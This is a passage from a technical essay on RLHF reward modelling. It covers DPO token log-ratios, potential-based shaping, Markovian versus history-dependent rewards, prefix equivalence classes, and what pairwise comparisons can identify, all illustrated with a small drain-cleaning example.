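Rafailov and colleagues also prove that rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one in the token-level MDP. Suppose two different rewards had the same $Q^*$. Working back from the ends of the responses, one reaches a step where the rewards differ but all later rewards are the same. The next prefix then has the same value under both rewards, so the Q-values at that step must differ, which contradicts the assumption. Conversely, any Q-function determines a reward, because rearranging the Bellman equation gives $r = Q - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}} - V(s_{t+1})$. The backward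 argument works because text only grows, so the process never returns to an earlier state. Related results in control required a discount factor below 1, which RLHF normally doesn't use.

A language model converts its next-token logits into probabilities with the same formula that turns $Q^*$ into a soft-optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, though they concede that this reward "may not be smooth or well-behaved". The conclusion is correct but weak, because it holds equally for a network with random weights, and only training on preferences connects the reward to anything people want.

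The correspondence matches rewards with Q-functions, and several Q-functions can share one policy. Suppose we add 1 to all three logits after the prefix FW. The next segment's probabilities stay the same, but the value of FW rises by 1. The implied reward for writing the warning falls by 1, and the implied reward for whatever comes next rises by 1. This is potential-based shaping again, and every response's total reward stays the same. Every reward has one shaped version that equals the log-ratio $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of some policy, so DPO's formula can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model allows. This does not establish which token rewards DPO can recover from comparisons of whole responses.

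### A summary with two planted errors

To test whether the token log-ratios are meaningful in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a job applicant asks whether to negotiate after an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed the offer to 250k and the job to a management position in a correct summary, then coloured each token by its log-ratio. The altered tokens stood out, while the others kept similar values. The same happened when they inserted a "busted knee" into a summary of a runner's post and an "iPhone" into one about cameras.

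The paper presents this as qualitative evidence and calls for larger studies. Three summaries with planted errors are too few to show how often the log-ratios miss an error or flag a correct token, and a wrong salary is an easy error to locate. Even perfect log-ratios would not always penalise the words a reader would blame. In FFI, a reader would object to the instruction given without a warning, but the table gives that instruction 0 and penalises the two pieces of filler, because no ending can succeed after FF.

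Zero is also not a neutral value for the log-ratio, because its average over tokens that the reference policy would write is $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Rafailov and colleagues use this to explain why, when they fine-tuned the model in the usual way before DPO, the log-ratios of chosen and rejected summaries both fell during DPO, even though the gap between them widened.

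### Why the Markov assumption excludes nothing here

Each prefix records the path that led to it, so exactly one path reaches each prefix. The prefixes form a tree, with the prompt at the root and the finished responses at the leaves. We can assign any score of the whole text, however complicated, as the reward for the step that reaches that text's leaf. The Markov assumption then holds for every possible score, so it doesn't restrict the reward model.

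Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make the same point in more general terms. They study when rewards can express a goal, which they define as preferences over histories and lotteries between histories. If the preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, some utility function $u$ represents them, and one can reward each step with the resulting change in utility, $u(\text{history plus step}) - u(\text{history})$. They call this solution trivial and point out that it may require a complete memory of the past. That is a serious problem for a robot that runs for months, but a language model writing one answer normally has the whole text in its context window.

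The term "non-Markovian" can still cause confusion. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) uses it for reward models that score a whole response, in contrast to "local" models that sum a policy's log-probabilities over the tokens. Each log-probability depends on the full prefix, so a local model also uses the entire history. The two kinds of model differ in whether the score is computed as a sum over tokens.

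### Why the assumption is a real restriction in control

In control, the state usually records things like position or sensor readings, and many paths lead to the same state. Researchers who learn control rewards from human feedback often assume that people judge each state and action independently and add up the results. According to *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022), this assumption fails when, for example, people care about the order of events. The paper addresses this by adding a hidden state that accumulates information over time.

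Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked what a Markovian reward can express when the states are fixed in advance. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each kind, they found tasks that no Markovian reward can express. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid where the state is the agent's position. Four policies are acceptable, one for each direction, but no Markovian reward makes exactly those four better than all others.

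Their proof uses an even smaller case, in which an agent passes through two states and must choose a different action in each. The second state does not record the action taken in the first. The drain example has the same structure if the state records only the position and the latest segment. WFI and FFF form one pair of responses, and WFF and FFI form another. In each pair, one response opens with a warning and the other with filler, and both continue with filler. From the state "two segments written, latest is filler", one response adds an instruction and the other adds more filler. Any Markovian reward on these states must therefore give both pairs the same total. Yet the scores of WFI and FFF sum to 1, while those of WFF and FFI sum to 0. Moving reward to earlier steps cannot fix this, and no Markovian reward on these states even ranks the four responses correctly.

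Such failures are common. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting in small environments. They tested each set with a linear program, which either finds rewards that satisfy all the required inequalities or shows that none exist. In almost every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another.

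Bowling and colleagues identify the condition that goals must meet for the reward to depend only on the latest step. Adding the same step in front of two histories may only multiply the difference in their utility by a factor between 0 and 1, which acts as the discount. Our rule, applied to texts of any length, breaks this condition. II and FF both score 0 on their own, but with a warning in front, II scores 1 and FF still scores 0. The warning changes the difference from 0 to 1, whereas multiplying 0 by any factor would leave it at 0.

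### Rankings of responses and requirements on policies

Prefix states remove this obstacle, because WF and FF become different states and an instruction can earn 1 after one and 0 after the other. The reward can now express any consistent ranking of responses. Each response has a final step that no other response shares, and the reward for that step can set the response's total to any value. Abel and colleagues' linear program therefore always has a solution for an ordering of complete responses. They mention history-based rewards but doubt that such rewards are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of histories grows so fast with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

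A Markovian reward on prefixes can also express risk aversion, at least within a single response. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that on fixed states a Markovian reward cannot reproduce a curved function of the total reward, such as one that prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. On the prefix tree, one can apply that function to the scores at the leaves.

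Requirements on the policy as a whole are harder to express as a reward. For a given prompt, the expected reward is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)R(x,y)$, a weighted average of scores. Suppose a developer wants the model to write WII half the time and FWI the other half. An average of two scores cannot exceed the higher one, so always writing the higher-scoring answer does at least as well. No reward on the prefix tree, or on any other description of the text, makes the mixture strictly best. Bowling and colleagues' independence axiom also rules out this preference, since it implies that anyone indifferent between two outcomes must be indifferent between either one and a coin toss over both.

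The KL penalty changes this because it is not linear in the probabilities. In the example with $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives each of the six successful responses a probability of 7.3% and each of the others 2.7%. This variety comes from the penalty, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, so a good answer with very low probability under the reference policy remains rare unless its score is very high.

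Other requirements cannot be expressed even with the KL penalty. A developer may want a model to recommend the same one of two equally good products however a customer words the question. Each wording is a separate prompt with its own tree, and both the expected reward and the KL penalty are sums over prompts, so Abel and colleagues' two-state argument applies again. The two consistent policies, which recommend either product A for both wordings or product B for both, have the same combined reward as the two inconsistent policies, so they cannot both score higher than the inconsistent ones. A score computed from both answers together could express the requirement. Limits on averages can also be impossible to express. Skalse and Abate show that a single reward can rank policies by several objectives only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them, which excludes a rule such as "be as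 helpful as possible, provided that at most 5% of answers lack a warning".

### What the token-level form is still good for

Samineni and colleagues regard the prefix description as a degenerate MDP, in which writing tokens only assembles one large action. This is a fair comment on what the reward can express, but the description also defines a value for every prefix, which learning algorithms can use. For example, the baseline of 1 that removed the noise after WI is the value of that prefix. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) still builds on the same states and values. It stresses that advantages have no closed form for language models, so PPO must estimate them from sampled responses.

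Developers can also use prefixes to create new kinds of data and reward. For machine translation, *MT-RewardTree* (2025) builds preference pairs from translations that share a prefix, so each pair compares only the continuations. Reinforced Token Optimization uses DPO's token log-ratios as rewards for PPO.

Search benefits too. Suppose an algorithm explores continuations $K$ tokens deep and looks for the highest sum of rewards and reference terms, plus the value of the prefix it reaches. By the shaping identity, this sum equals

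$$V^*(s_0) + \beta\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}\log\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The best continuation is therefore the most probable one under the optimal policy, and searching for it requires no separate value network. Rafailov and colleagues tried this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step. On 256 held-out Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15% over a single beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. A DPO-trained model only approximates the optimal policy, and searching with more beams finds more of the approximation's errors.

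The tree removes one of the main benefits of a Markov state, which is that every path reaching the state can reuse its value. Only one path reaches each prefix, so WI and FWI have separate values even though both have already succeeded. Any sharing has to come from the neural network, which may or may not treat similar prefixes alike. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, find that most current methods rely on the returns of complete responses, and that few update one estimate from another, as the Bellman equation allows. They see an opportunity here, since such updates are well established elsewhere in reinforcement learning. These updates may also be rare because a tree gives them little to reuse. A more compact state would give them more by letting paths merge.

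## Third view: the reward depends on a small memory of the text

Paths can merge only where the differences between prefixes don't affect the final score. On the third view, it is therefore useful to ask how much of the prefix we must remember to compute that score. For a small example, we can answer this by counting.

### Counting equivalent prefixes

Call two prefixes equivalent if every continuation gives them the same final score. In the drain example, WW and WF are equivalent because an instruction brings either of them to 1 and any other segment leaves them at 0. WW and II are not, because nothing can rescue II. Responses have exactly three segments, so only prefixes of the same length can take the same continuations. The classes are:

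| Segments written | Prefixes | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | the empty prefix |
| 1 | 3 | W; F; I |
| 2 | 9 | WI; {WW, WF, FW}; {FF, FI, IW, II, IF} |
| 3 | 27 | the 6 that score 1; the 21 that score 0 |

The 40 prefixes fall into nine classes. FF belongs with the failures because one remaining segment cannot hold both a warning and an instruction. If responses could have any length, FF could still lead to success and position would not matter. The classes would then reduce to the four states of the machine in the first section: nothing yet, warned, succeeded and failed.

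The match reflects a general result, the Myhill-Nerode theorem, which the thesis *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) sets out for machines that accept or reject texts. A finite machine can recognise a set of texts exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest such machine has one state per class. *Minimality of Random Moore Automata under Prefix-Dependent Congruences* (2026) allows for scores with more than two values and for responses that are limited in length. Its machines produce an output in every state, and its definition puts two prefixes in different classes if some continuation permitted after both leads to different outputs or to different sets of permitted next symbols. Applied to the drain example, this definition gives the nine classes in the table and one more for texts that are too long.

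### When the count is informative

A machine with one state per prefix can fit any score on responses of bounded length, so every such score is "finite-memory". The term is informative only when the memory is much smaller than the tree of prefixes.

For a real reward model, the exact count is almost useless, because a neural network will return slightly different numbers for WWI and WFI, and then WW and WF are no longer equivalent. Some tolerance is necessary, but closeness within a tolerance does not sort scores into classes. With a tolerance of 0.1, a score of 0.50 is close to 0.58, and 0.58 is close to 0.66, but 0.50 is not close to 0.66. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (2024) has the same problem when it compares prefixes by a language model's next-symbol probabilities, and it needs a true equivalence relation to obtain classes. Rounding scores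 to one decimal place gives such a relation, though it separates 0.54 from 0.56.

The number of classes can also make a memory look larger than it is. Suppose a response makes 20 independent yes-or-no claims, and the score drops if a later sentence contradicts any of them. If two prefixes differ on a claim, a next sentence that repeats one prefix's version contradicts the other's, so the two get different scores. There are therefore $2^{20}$ classes, about a million. A machine that lists its states needs one for each class, while a network that stores the record as a vector needs only 20 bits.

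### Whether a trained network merges prefixes

Even if a small memory is enough to compute the score, the trained network may not have learned it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built two tests for this from the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same true state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that distinguish them.

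These continuations may have to be long. In the drain example, a single added segment cannot distinguish the prefixes F and I, because the score is always 0. Adding WI distinguishes them, since FWI scores 1 and IWI scores 0.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides, where the true state is the current intersection. The models' next turns were valid nearly 100% of the time. But the street maps reconstructed from the models contained impossible streets, and the models' routes failed when the researchers added detours. These models generate sequences rather than score them. To run the same test on a reward model, researchers would append identical continuations to two prefixes and compare the scores. A reward model could likewise give sensible scores on ordinary responses and still fail this test.

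### Memory in the score, the policy and the annotator

Computing the score requires tracking all nine classes, but a policy may be able to track less. Every ending after WI scores 1 and every ending after II scores 0, so the choice of ending doesn't matter in either case. If we merge prefixes whose scores differ by the same constant under every continuation, the nine classes become seven. A policy that only has to maximise the score from the start can always write WII, which requires tracking only its position.

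With the KL penalty, a policy may need much more memory than the score does, because the reference policy depends on the whole prefix. Suppose the reference policy follows WW with an instruction a third of the time and WF with an instruction 90% of the time. The two prefixes are equivalent for the score, but the average score under the reference policy is 0.33 after WW and 0.9 after WF. Their soft values also differ, because they average over the reference policy's continuations. A memory large enough to compute the score may therefore not be enough to compute the value function.

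The annotator's memory can also affect the label. An annotator who has forgotten the start of a long answer may not remember whether the warning came first, and one who has just read several careless answers may judge the next one leniently. Forgetting makes the label depend on only part of the text, and a reward model can learn that pattern. The leniency depends on the answers the annotator read earlier, so a reward model given only the current prompt and response can at best average over it.

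### Recurrent reward models in control

Control researchers had already tried to learn such memories from data. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early and colleagues write the total reward of a trajectory as

$$G = \sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),$$

where the hidden state $h$ is the memory. It can stand for a fact about the environment that the state omits or for the evaluator's own frame of mind. They fitted $R$ and $\delta$ together with an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a vector at each step, and limited the vector to two numbers. The training labels were total rewards for whole trajectories.

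One of Early and colleagues' five tasks resembles the drain example, because a treasure gives a reward only if the agent has first collected a key. The mean squared error of the predicted totals was 7.76 for a Markovian model and 0.39 for their preferred LSTM. They then gave the agent both the learned reward and the learned hidden state, so that the policy had the memory too. On two tasks, this agent did better than one given the true hidden state and reward. But a programmed scoring rule supplied all the labels, and they left human labelling to future work.

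*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used real human comparisons. It kept the Bradley-Terry form but replaced the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on the trajectory up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole trajectory, so a few memorable moments can dominate a judgement. On maze navigation, agents trained with this model averaged 49.4, compared with 20.2 for a Markovian reward, 24.3 for an LSTM reward and 58.8 for the task's own reward.

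Memory alone does not explain the gain. The LSTM also had memory, but it barely helped in the mazes and did worse than the Markovian reward on robot-arm tasks (68.7% success against 72.8%). Kim and colleagues also trained the agents on $\hat r_t$ without the weights, so the agents did not maximise the quantity that had been fitted to the comparisons. Kim and colleagues point out that reward models for language already use transformers that read the whole text. For text, control research adds the attempt to make the memory small and explicit.

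### Internal states of the person giving feedback

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, add the annotator's memory to the decision process. In their language-model example, the visible state $s_h$ is the text so far and the action $a_h$ is the next token. The annotator also has an internal state $u_h$, such as amusement, frustration or confidence that the text is becoming coherent, and their satisfaction is $r_h(s_h,u_h,a_h)$. The learner observes neither the internal state nor the satisfaction, only noisy feedback at $p$ of the $H$ steps. A single judgement at the end gives $p = 1$, and grading each step of a proof gives a larger $p$.

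The feedback is either cardinal or dueling. Cardinal feedback rates one response, for example as good or bad, with a probability that depends on $r_h$. Dueling feedback compares two responses and depends on the difference $r_{h,1} - r_{h,2}$. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case of dueling feedback.

In the general definition, the internal state may depend randomly on the whole text and on all earlier internal states, but the visible state must have Markovian transitions. A reward machine is much more restrictive, because its next state depends only on its current state and the latest events. Kausik and colleagues prove that replacing the hidden process with the distribution of $u_h$ given the visible history leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged. For the policy, the annotator's memory is therefore equivalent to a history-dependent reward.

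Their guarantees require the stronger assumption that the visible history determines the internal state through some unknown function from a known class. Two people who read the same text must then be in the same state, so any disagreement between them counts as noise in the feedback. This excludes the lenient annotator described above, whose state depends on earlier answers.

Kausik and colleagues also show that a policy without memory can earn less reward than one with memory. In their example, an agent starts in the first of two states and afterwards lands in either with equal probability. It earns 1 if it takes action 2 until the second state appears and action 1 from then on. If the agent is in the first state at the third step, it may or may not have visited the second state already. A policy that sees only the current state and the step number has to guess, so it earns at most 3/4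 on average, while a policy with memory can earn 1. Ordinary language models avoid this problem because they read the whole prefix, but a policy with a compressed input could have it.

### What the guarantees depend on

Kausik and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total shortfall against the best policy over $T$ episodes. Their first algorithm, POR-UCRL, keeps every model of the environment and the reward that still fits the data, and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. With high probability its regret is at most

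$$\tilde O\Big(\big(pS\sqrt{HA} + \textstyle\sum_h \sqrt{d_{E,h}\,d_{C,h}}\,\big)\sqrt{T}\Big).$$

Here $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of visible states and actions, the sum is over the steps with feedback, and $\tilde O$ omits constant and logarithmic factors. $d_{C,h}$ measures the size of the class of candidate rewards. The eluder dimension $d_{E,h}$ measures how often a reward estimate that fits all the earlier histories can still be wrong on a new one.

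The first term is the regret from learning the transitions. Treating each history as a state would make this term grow exponentially with $H$, and avoiding that growth is the main improvement that Kausik and colleagues claim. The improvement matters little for text, because the visible state is already the full history and the transitions are known in advance. For text, the regret comes from the second term, which depends on how complicated the reward can be. If each response receives one judgement and the reward is determined by $d$ known features of the text with unknown weights, then $d_{E,h}$ and $d_{C,h}$ are both about $d$ and the regret grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, whatever the size of the memory.

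Their combination lock shows that a small memory can still be hard to learn. With $H = 4$ digits and $A = 10$ options for each, the lock has 11,111 prefixes but only nine classes, each defined by the position and whether every digit so far is correct. If the lock clicks faintly after each correct digit, a learner can find the digits one at a time. Kausik and colleagues define a dimension that captures this step-by-step learning. For this lock it is 10, while the standard measure is at least 9,998. They use the new dimension to bound the regret of GOLF, an existing algorithm that learns $Q$-functions on histories.

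If the feedback comes only at the end, both measures are at least 9,998, and every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{A^H T}$. The nine classes are the same in both cases, but they help only if the learner can find out which class a prefix belongs to, and it can infer very little about that from a single final score. This is a worst case, because a pretrained language model starts with better guesses than random combinations.

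Cardinal algorithms need a further change to learn from comparisons. Kausik and colleagues prove that running one unchanged, with each pair of responses treated as a single trial, always gives regret proportional to $T$ unless all policies are equally good. The algorithm would learn to produce one excellent response and one terrible one, because this pair gives the largest difference. Their method instead considers only policies that could still be optimal and compares the pair whose difference is most uncertain. With POR-UCRL's confidence sets, the regret bound then has the same form as in the cardinal case.

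### Replacing the action history with a state

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) applies the idea of a compact state to the policy. Reinforcement learning often makes a language model more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes, without enabling it to solve new ones. Yuan and Xie attribute this limit to using an ever-growing action history as the state. In their method, a separate transition function computes the next state from the current state and the latest action, and the policy sees only that state.

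The first example is a combination lock with ten steps and two actions per step. A correct action advances the agent, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 except the one that reaches the goal. A small network given the current state learned the combination within about 30,000 training steps. A similar network given only its past actions had not reached the goal after 800,000.

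Yuan and Xie attribute the difference to the number of possible inputs, which is ten for the first network and exponentially many for the second. But the first network also received more information. Its next input showed whether it had advanced, just as a click would. The second network received the same penalty after right and wrong actions, so it could not tell them apart. The past actions determine the current state, but computing it requires knowing the combination.

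Their language-model experiments do not have this problem, because one can work out the current board from the rules and the starting board. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes around a warehouse) and Futoshiki (a number grid with inequality signs). The only reward was 1 for a solved puzzle. At test time, a second model predicted each new board. Replacing the action history with the current board raised accuracy from 92.3% to 97.1% on Sudoku, from 2.5% to 76.1% on Sokoban and from 0.2% to 75.0% on Futoshiki.

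A third version saw every past board and move as well as the current board. Yuan and Xie's more detailed results, which differ slightly from the headline figures for the action history, separate the effect of seeing the board from that of dropping the history:

| Input to the policy | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting board and past moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| All boards and past moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
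| Current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |

Seeing the board accounts for about three quarters of the gain on Sokoban and well over half on Futoshiki. Dropping the history accounts for the rest. The approach also did better on the ceiling that motivated the work, measured as the share of Sokoban puzzles a model solved at least once in 128 attempts. After initial supervised training, reinforcement learning lowered this share from 22% to 4% for the action-history model and raised it from 28% to 81% for the model that saw the current board.

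Poor credit assignment may explain part of the gap. In another experiment, Yuan and Xie skipped the supervised stage and gave each move its true optimal advantage, so the learner did not have to work out which moves mattered. The action-history model then reached 54.8% on Futoshiki, against 64.8% for the model that saw only the board. But with a different small model on Sudoku, the scores were still 28.9% and 83.4%, so working out the state remained a serious difficulty there.

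### The sample-complexity bounds

Yuan and Xie support the experiments with two upper bounds on how far the best policy found in training falls short of the optimal one. Both assume deterministic transitions and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. For a policy that sees an estimated state, the bound is

$$J(\pi^\star) - \max_t J(\pi^{(t)}) \;\le\; H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\,C\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_{\mathcal P}.$$

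Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the optimisation error, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in the estimated advantages, and $\varepsilon_{\mathcal P}$ is the chance that the transition model predicts the wrong next state. The factor $C$ measures how well the training policy covers the optimal policy's state-action pairs. For a policy that sees the action history, the last term disappears, but $C$ then measures coverage of whole histories and in the worst case grows exponentially with $H$.

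Yuan and Xie compare two upper bounds and conclude that Markov states exponentially reduce the amount of data needed, but a larger upper bound does not prove that learning from histories needs more data. The last term also makes the bound useful only if the transition model is very accurate. The total reward cannot exceed $H$, so the bound is uninformative unless $\varepsilon_{\mathcal P}$ is below $1/(2H^2)$, which is one error in 200 predictions for ten steps and one in 5,000 for fifty.

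### How far this carries over to preference-trained models

A puzzle's board is a known state, and a program can check the solution. Yuan and Xie reply that many practical tasks have similar states. In debugging, the state is the current code and the latest test results, and in mathematics it is the results proved so far. They also note that their models do not need the real environment at test time, although they used it during training.

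The experiments also ran without step-by-step reasoning. When the model could reason, it predicted future boards in its own text and tried to solve the whole puzzle at once, which Yuan and Xie say defeats the purpose of dividing the problem into steps. Since a reasoning model can already write down a state for itself, the large gaps in the table may not apply to it.

Yuan and Xie allow two histories to share a state only if they lead to the same future transitions and rewards. This condition extends prefix equivalence to environments that respond to the model. Existing summarisation methods do not enforce it, so a summary of a drain-cleaning answer could leave out whether the warning came first.

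More importantly for RLHF, Yuan and Xie changed what the policy sees but not the reward, which was already a simple function of the final board. A preference model has no such board as input, and some of its judgements may depend on most of the text. Whether a joke in the last paragraph is welcome may depend on a bereavement mentioned in the first, and a contradiction can involve any earlier claim. By contrast, if tone were the average of whole-number sentence ratings from 1 to 5, a running total and a sentence count would be enough, with at most 201 possible totals after 50 sentences.

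Yuan and Xie's example of repeated revision comes closest to this case. They propose keeping only the latest draft as the state. This removes the history of edits, but a reward model still has to read the whole draft to judge it.

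## What comparisons of whole responses can determine

All three views take the score as given, but in RLHF developers have to infer it from comparisons. Some features of the score would stay unknown even with unlimited data. To find them, suppose that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and compare every pair of responses to a prompt as often as we like.

### Scores up to one constant per prompt

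The comparisons then reveal the exact probability $P$ that annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, and inverting the logistic function gives

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

This fixes the difference between any two responses to the same prompt. Differences add up, so annotators do not even need to compare every pair, provided that some chain of comparisons links any two responses. Two scoring functions fit such data equally well exactly when

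$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

for some number $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt.

The size of the reward differences comes from the annotators' inconsistency. If they always preferred successful responses to failed ones, the data would determine the ranking but no finite reward gap, because a larger gap would always lower the loss.

The constant $c(x)$ does not change the best policy for a prompt. It shifts every policy's expected score by the same amount, and in the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, the factor $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the normaliser $Z(x)$. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) notes the same limit for DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio between the trained and reference policies. *Reward Auditor* (2025) accordingly drops the prompt term when it ranks responses to one prompt.

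Comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine how scores compare across prompts. Suppose a developer wants to regenerate every answer that scores below 0.5. A reward model that gives the two drain responses scores of 5 and 6 instead of 0 and 1 fits the comparisons equally well, but neither response then falls below the threshold.

Labels on single responses, such as a thumbs-up, also depend on the absolute level. *GIFT* (2025) counts this against DPO, which needs pairs because nobody can compute $Z(x)$. One way around this is to fit the log-ratio directly to labels of "correct" and "incorrect", as in the implicit process reward models that Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, set out to improve. This amounts to setting the prompt's constant to zero. But the log-ratios obey

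$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\hat r(x,y)\Big) = 1, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

so they cannot be positive for every response, even when every response is correct. When Gao and colleagues update their own model during reinforcement learning, they add an offset for each prompt, equal to the log-odds of a correct answer among its sampled responses.

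### Thirty-nine rewards and twenty-six differences

Now suppose that annotators credit each segment separately and compare responses by their totals. The small example has three possible rewards for the first segment, nine for the second and 27 for the third, or 39 in all. (The third segment ends the response, without a separate end marker.) The 27 total scores have only 26 independent differences, so even perfect data leave 39 − 26 = 13 dimensions of the rewards undetermined.

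There are also 13 unfinished prefixes: the empty one, three of one segment and nine of two. This is no coincidence, because the free dimensions are the potentials of these prefixes. Suppose that two sets of segment rewards, $r$ and $r'$, fit the same comparisons. Their totals then differ by the same constant $c$ for every response. Define

$$\Phi(s) = \sum_{\text{steps up to } s} (r' - r) \; - \; c.$$

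This potential is zero at every finished response and changes by $r' - r$ along each step. The two sets of rewards therefore differ by potential-based shaping. Conversely, any choice of 13 potentials gives rewards that fit equally well, and different choices give different rewards.

The following table shows four of these equivalent sets of rewards for two responses. In the third row, an opening warning earns 1 immediately, but a response that then fails loses 1 at the end. The last row gives the optimal policy's log-ratios when $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy is uniform.

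| Where the reward falls | WIF | WFF |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| At the first instruction, if it settles success | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| At an opening warning, with a refund on failure | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1 |
| DPO log-ratios | 0.35, 0.33, 0.00 | 0.35, −0.22, −0.45 |

WIF beats WFF by 1 in every row, so an annotator who values the warning itself and one who values only an instruction that comes with a warning would produce identical data.

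The share of dimensions that are free shrinks as the vocabulary grows, from one in three here to one in 50,000 for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Even so, the $T$ token rewards of any particular response can take any values, because the response passes through $T$ unfinished prefixes whose potentials can be adjusted. The comparisons do determine some differences in reward between alternatives. After WF, for example, an instruction must earn 1 more than filler as the final segment, because both choices end the response.

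### One representative of each class

Rafailov and colleagues claim in a section heading that DPO can represent any dense reward, meaning one that can be given at every token. Rewards that differ only by a potential form a class, and DPO can learn only the member of each class that is a log-ratio of policies. That member may not be the annotator's actual reward.

DPO selects one member because the policy's probabilities for the next segment must sum to 1 at each unfinished prefix. This places 13 conditions on the 39 log-ratios, leaving 26 free numbers, as many as the comparisons determine. The conditions come from the policy's form and the choice of reference policy, so they carry no information about the annotator.

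Changing the reference policy can reverse the sign of a segment's credit even when the annotators and the scores stay the same. With the uniform reference policy and $\beta = 1$, the filler in WFI has a log-ratio of −0.22. If the reference policy instead follows WF with an instruction 90% of the time, and nothing else changes, the filler's log-ratio becomes +0.11 because it now leads to a prefix from which success is likely.

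Some methods nevertheless use the log-ratios as estimates of what each token contributes. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) train a small model with DPO and select the tokens with the highest log-ratios in preferred responses and the lowest in rejected ones. They then train a larger model on only those tokens. Their theorem assumes that the response's score is a sum of token rewards, as any score can be written, and concludes that DPO fits "another reward function" with the same totals. That function can give individual tokens different rewards from the original, because the derivation drops the change in value at each step. For example, keeping only the highest-reward segment of WIF would select the filler under the first row of the table, the instruction under the second and the warning under the third.

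Yang, Liu and colleagues report better results than competing methods from training on 30% of the tokens. This is evidence that the log-ratios are useful for choosing training data, though they can be useful without matching anyone's token rewards. The tokens selected may also depend on when in training the selection is made. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of DPO's token rewards during training and found limited overlap between the top 20% of tokens at earlier stages and the top 20% at the end. In a separate run with learned weights for each token, the early and final top 20% shared 33.6% of their tokens, compared with 20% expected by chance. Some of this change may be due to learning, since the total scores also change during training.

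### Scores for unfinished responses

A network trained to score whole responses also gives partial responses a score. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that this score can be arbitrary. They write it as the sum of the token rewards so far. The Bradley-Terry loss constrains this sum only for complete responses, so the system of equations has more unknowns than the data can determine. In the small example, the 12 non-empty unfinished prefixes can have any scores. These 12 scores and the prompt's constant account for the 13 free dimensions found earlier.

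The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a trained network's partial scores might still be sensible because it computes all its scores with the same parameters. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of human-written summaries, cut to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length or left whole. Two people judged which summary in each pair looked more promising. Excluding ties, the reward model agreed with them on 80% of the whole pairs but only 50%, 43% and 50% of the shortened ones, which is no better than guessing. However, each percentage comes from at most ten pairs, and people may also find partial summaries hard to judge.

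Partial scores matter most in reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged and uses a reward model to steer its choice of each token. At prefix $s$, each candidate token $a$ receives

$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) + \lambda\, r(s \text{ followed by } a),$$

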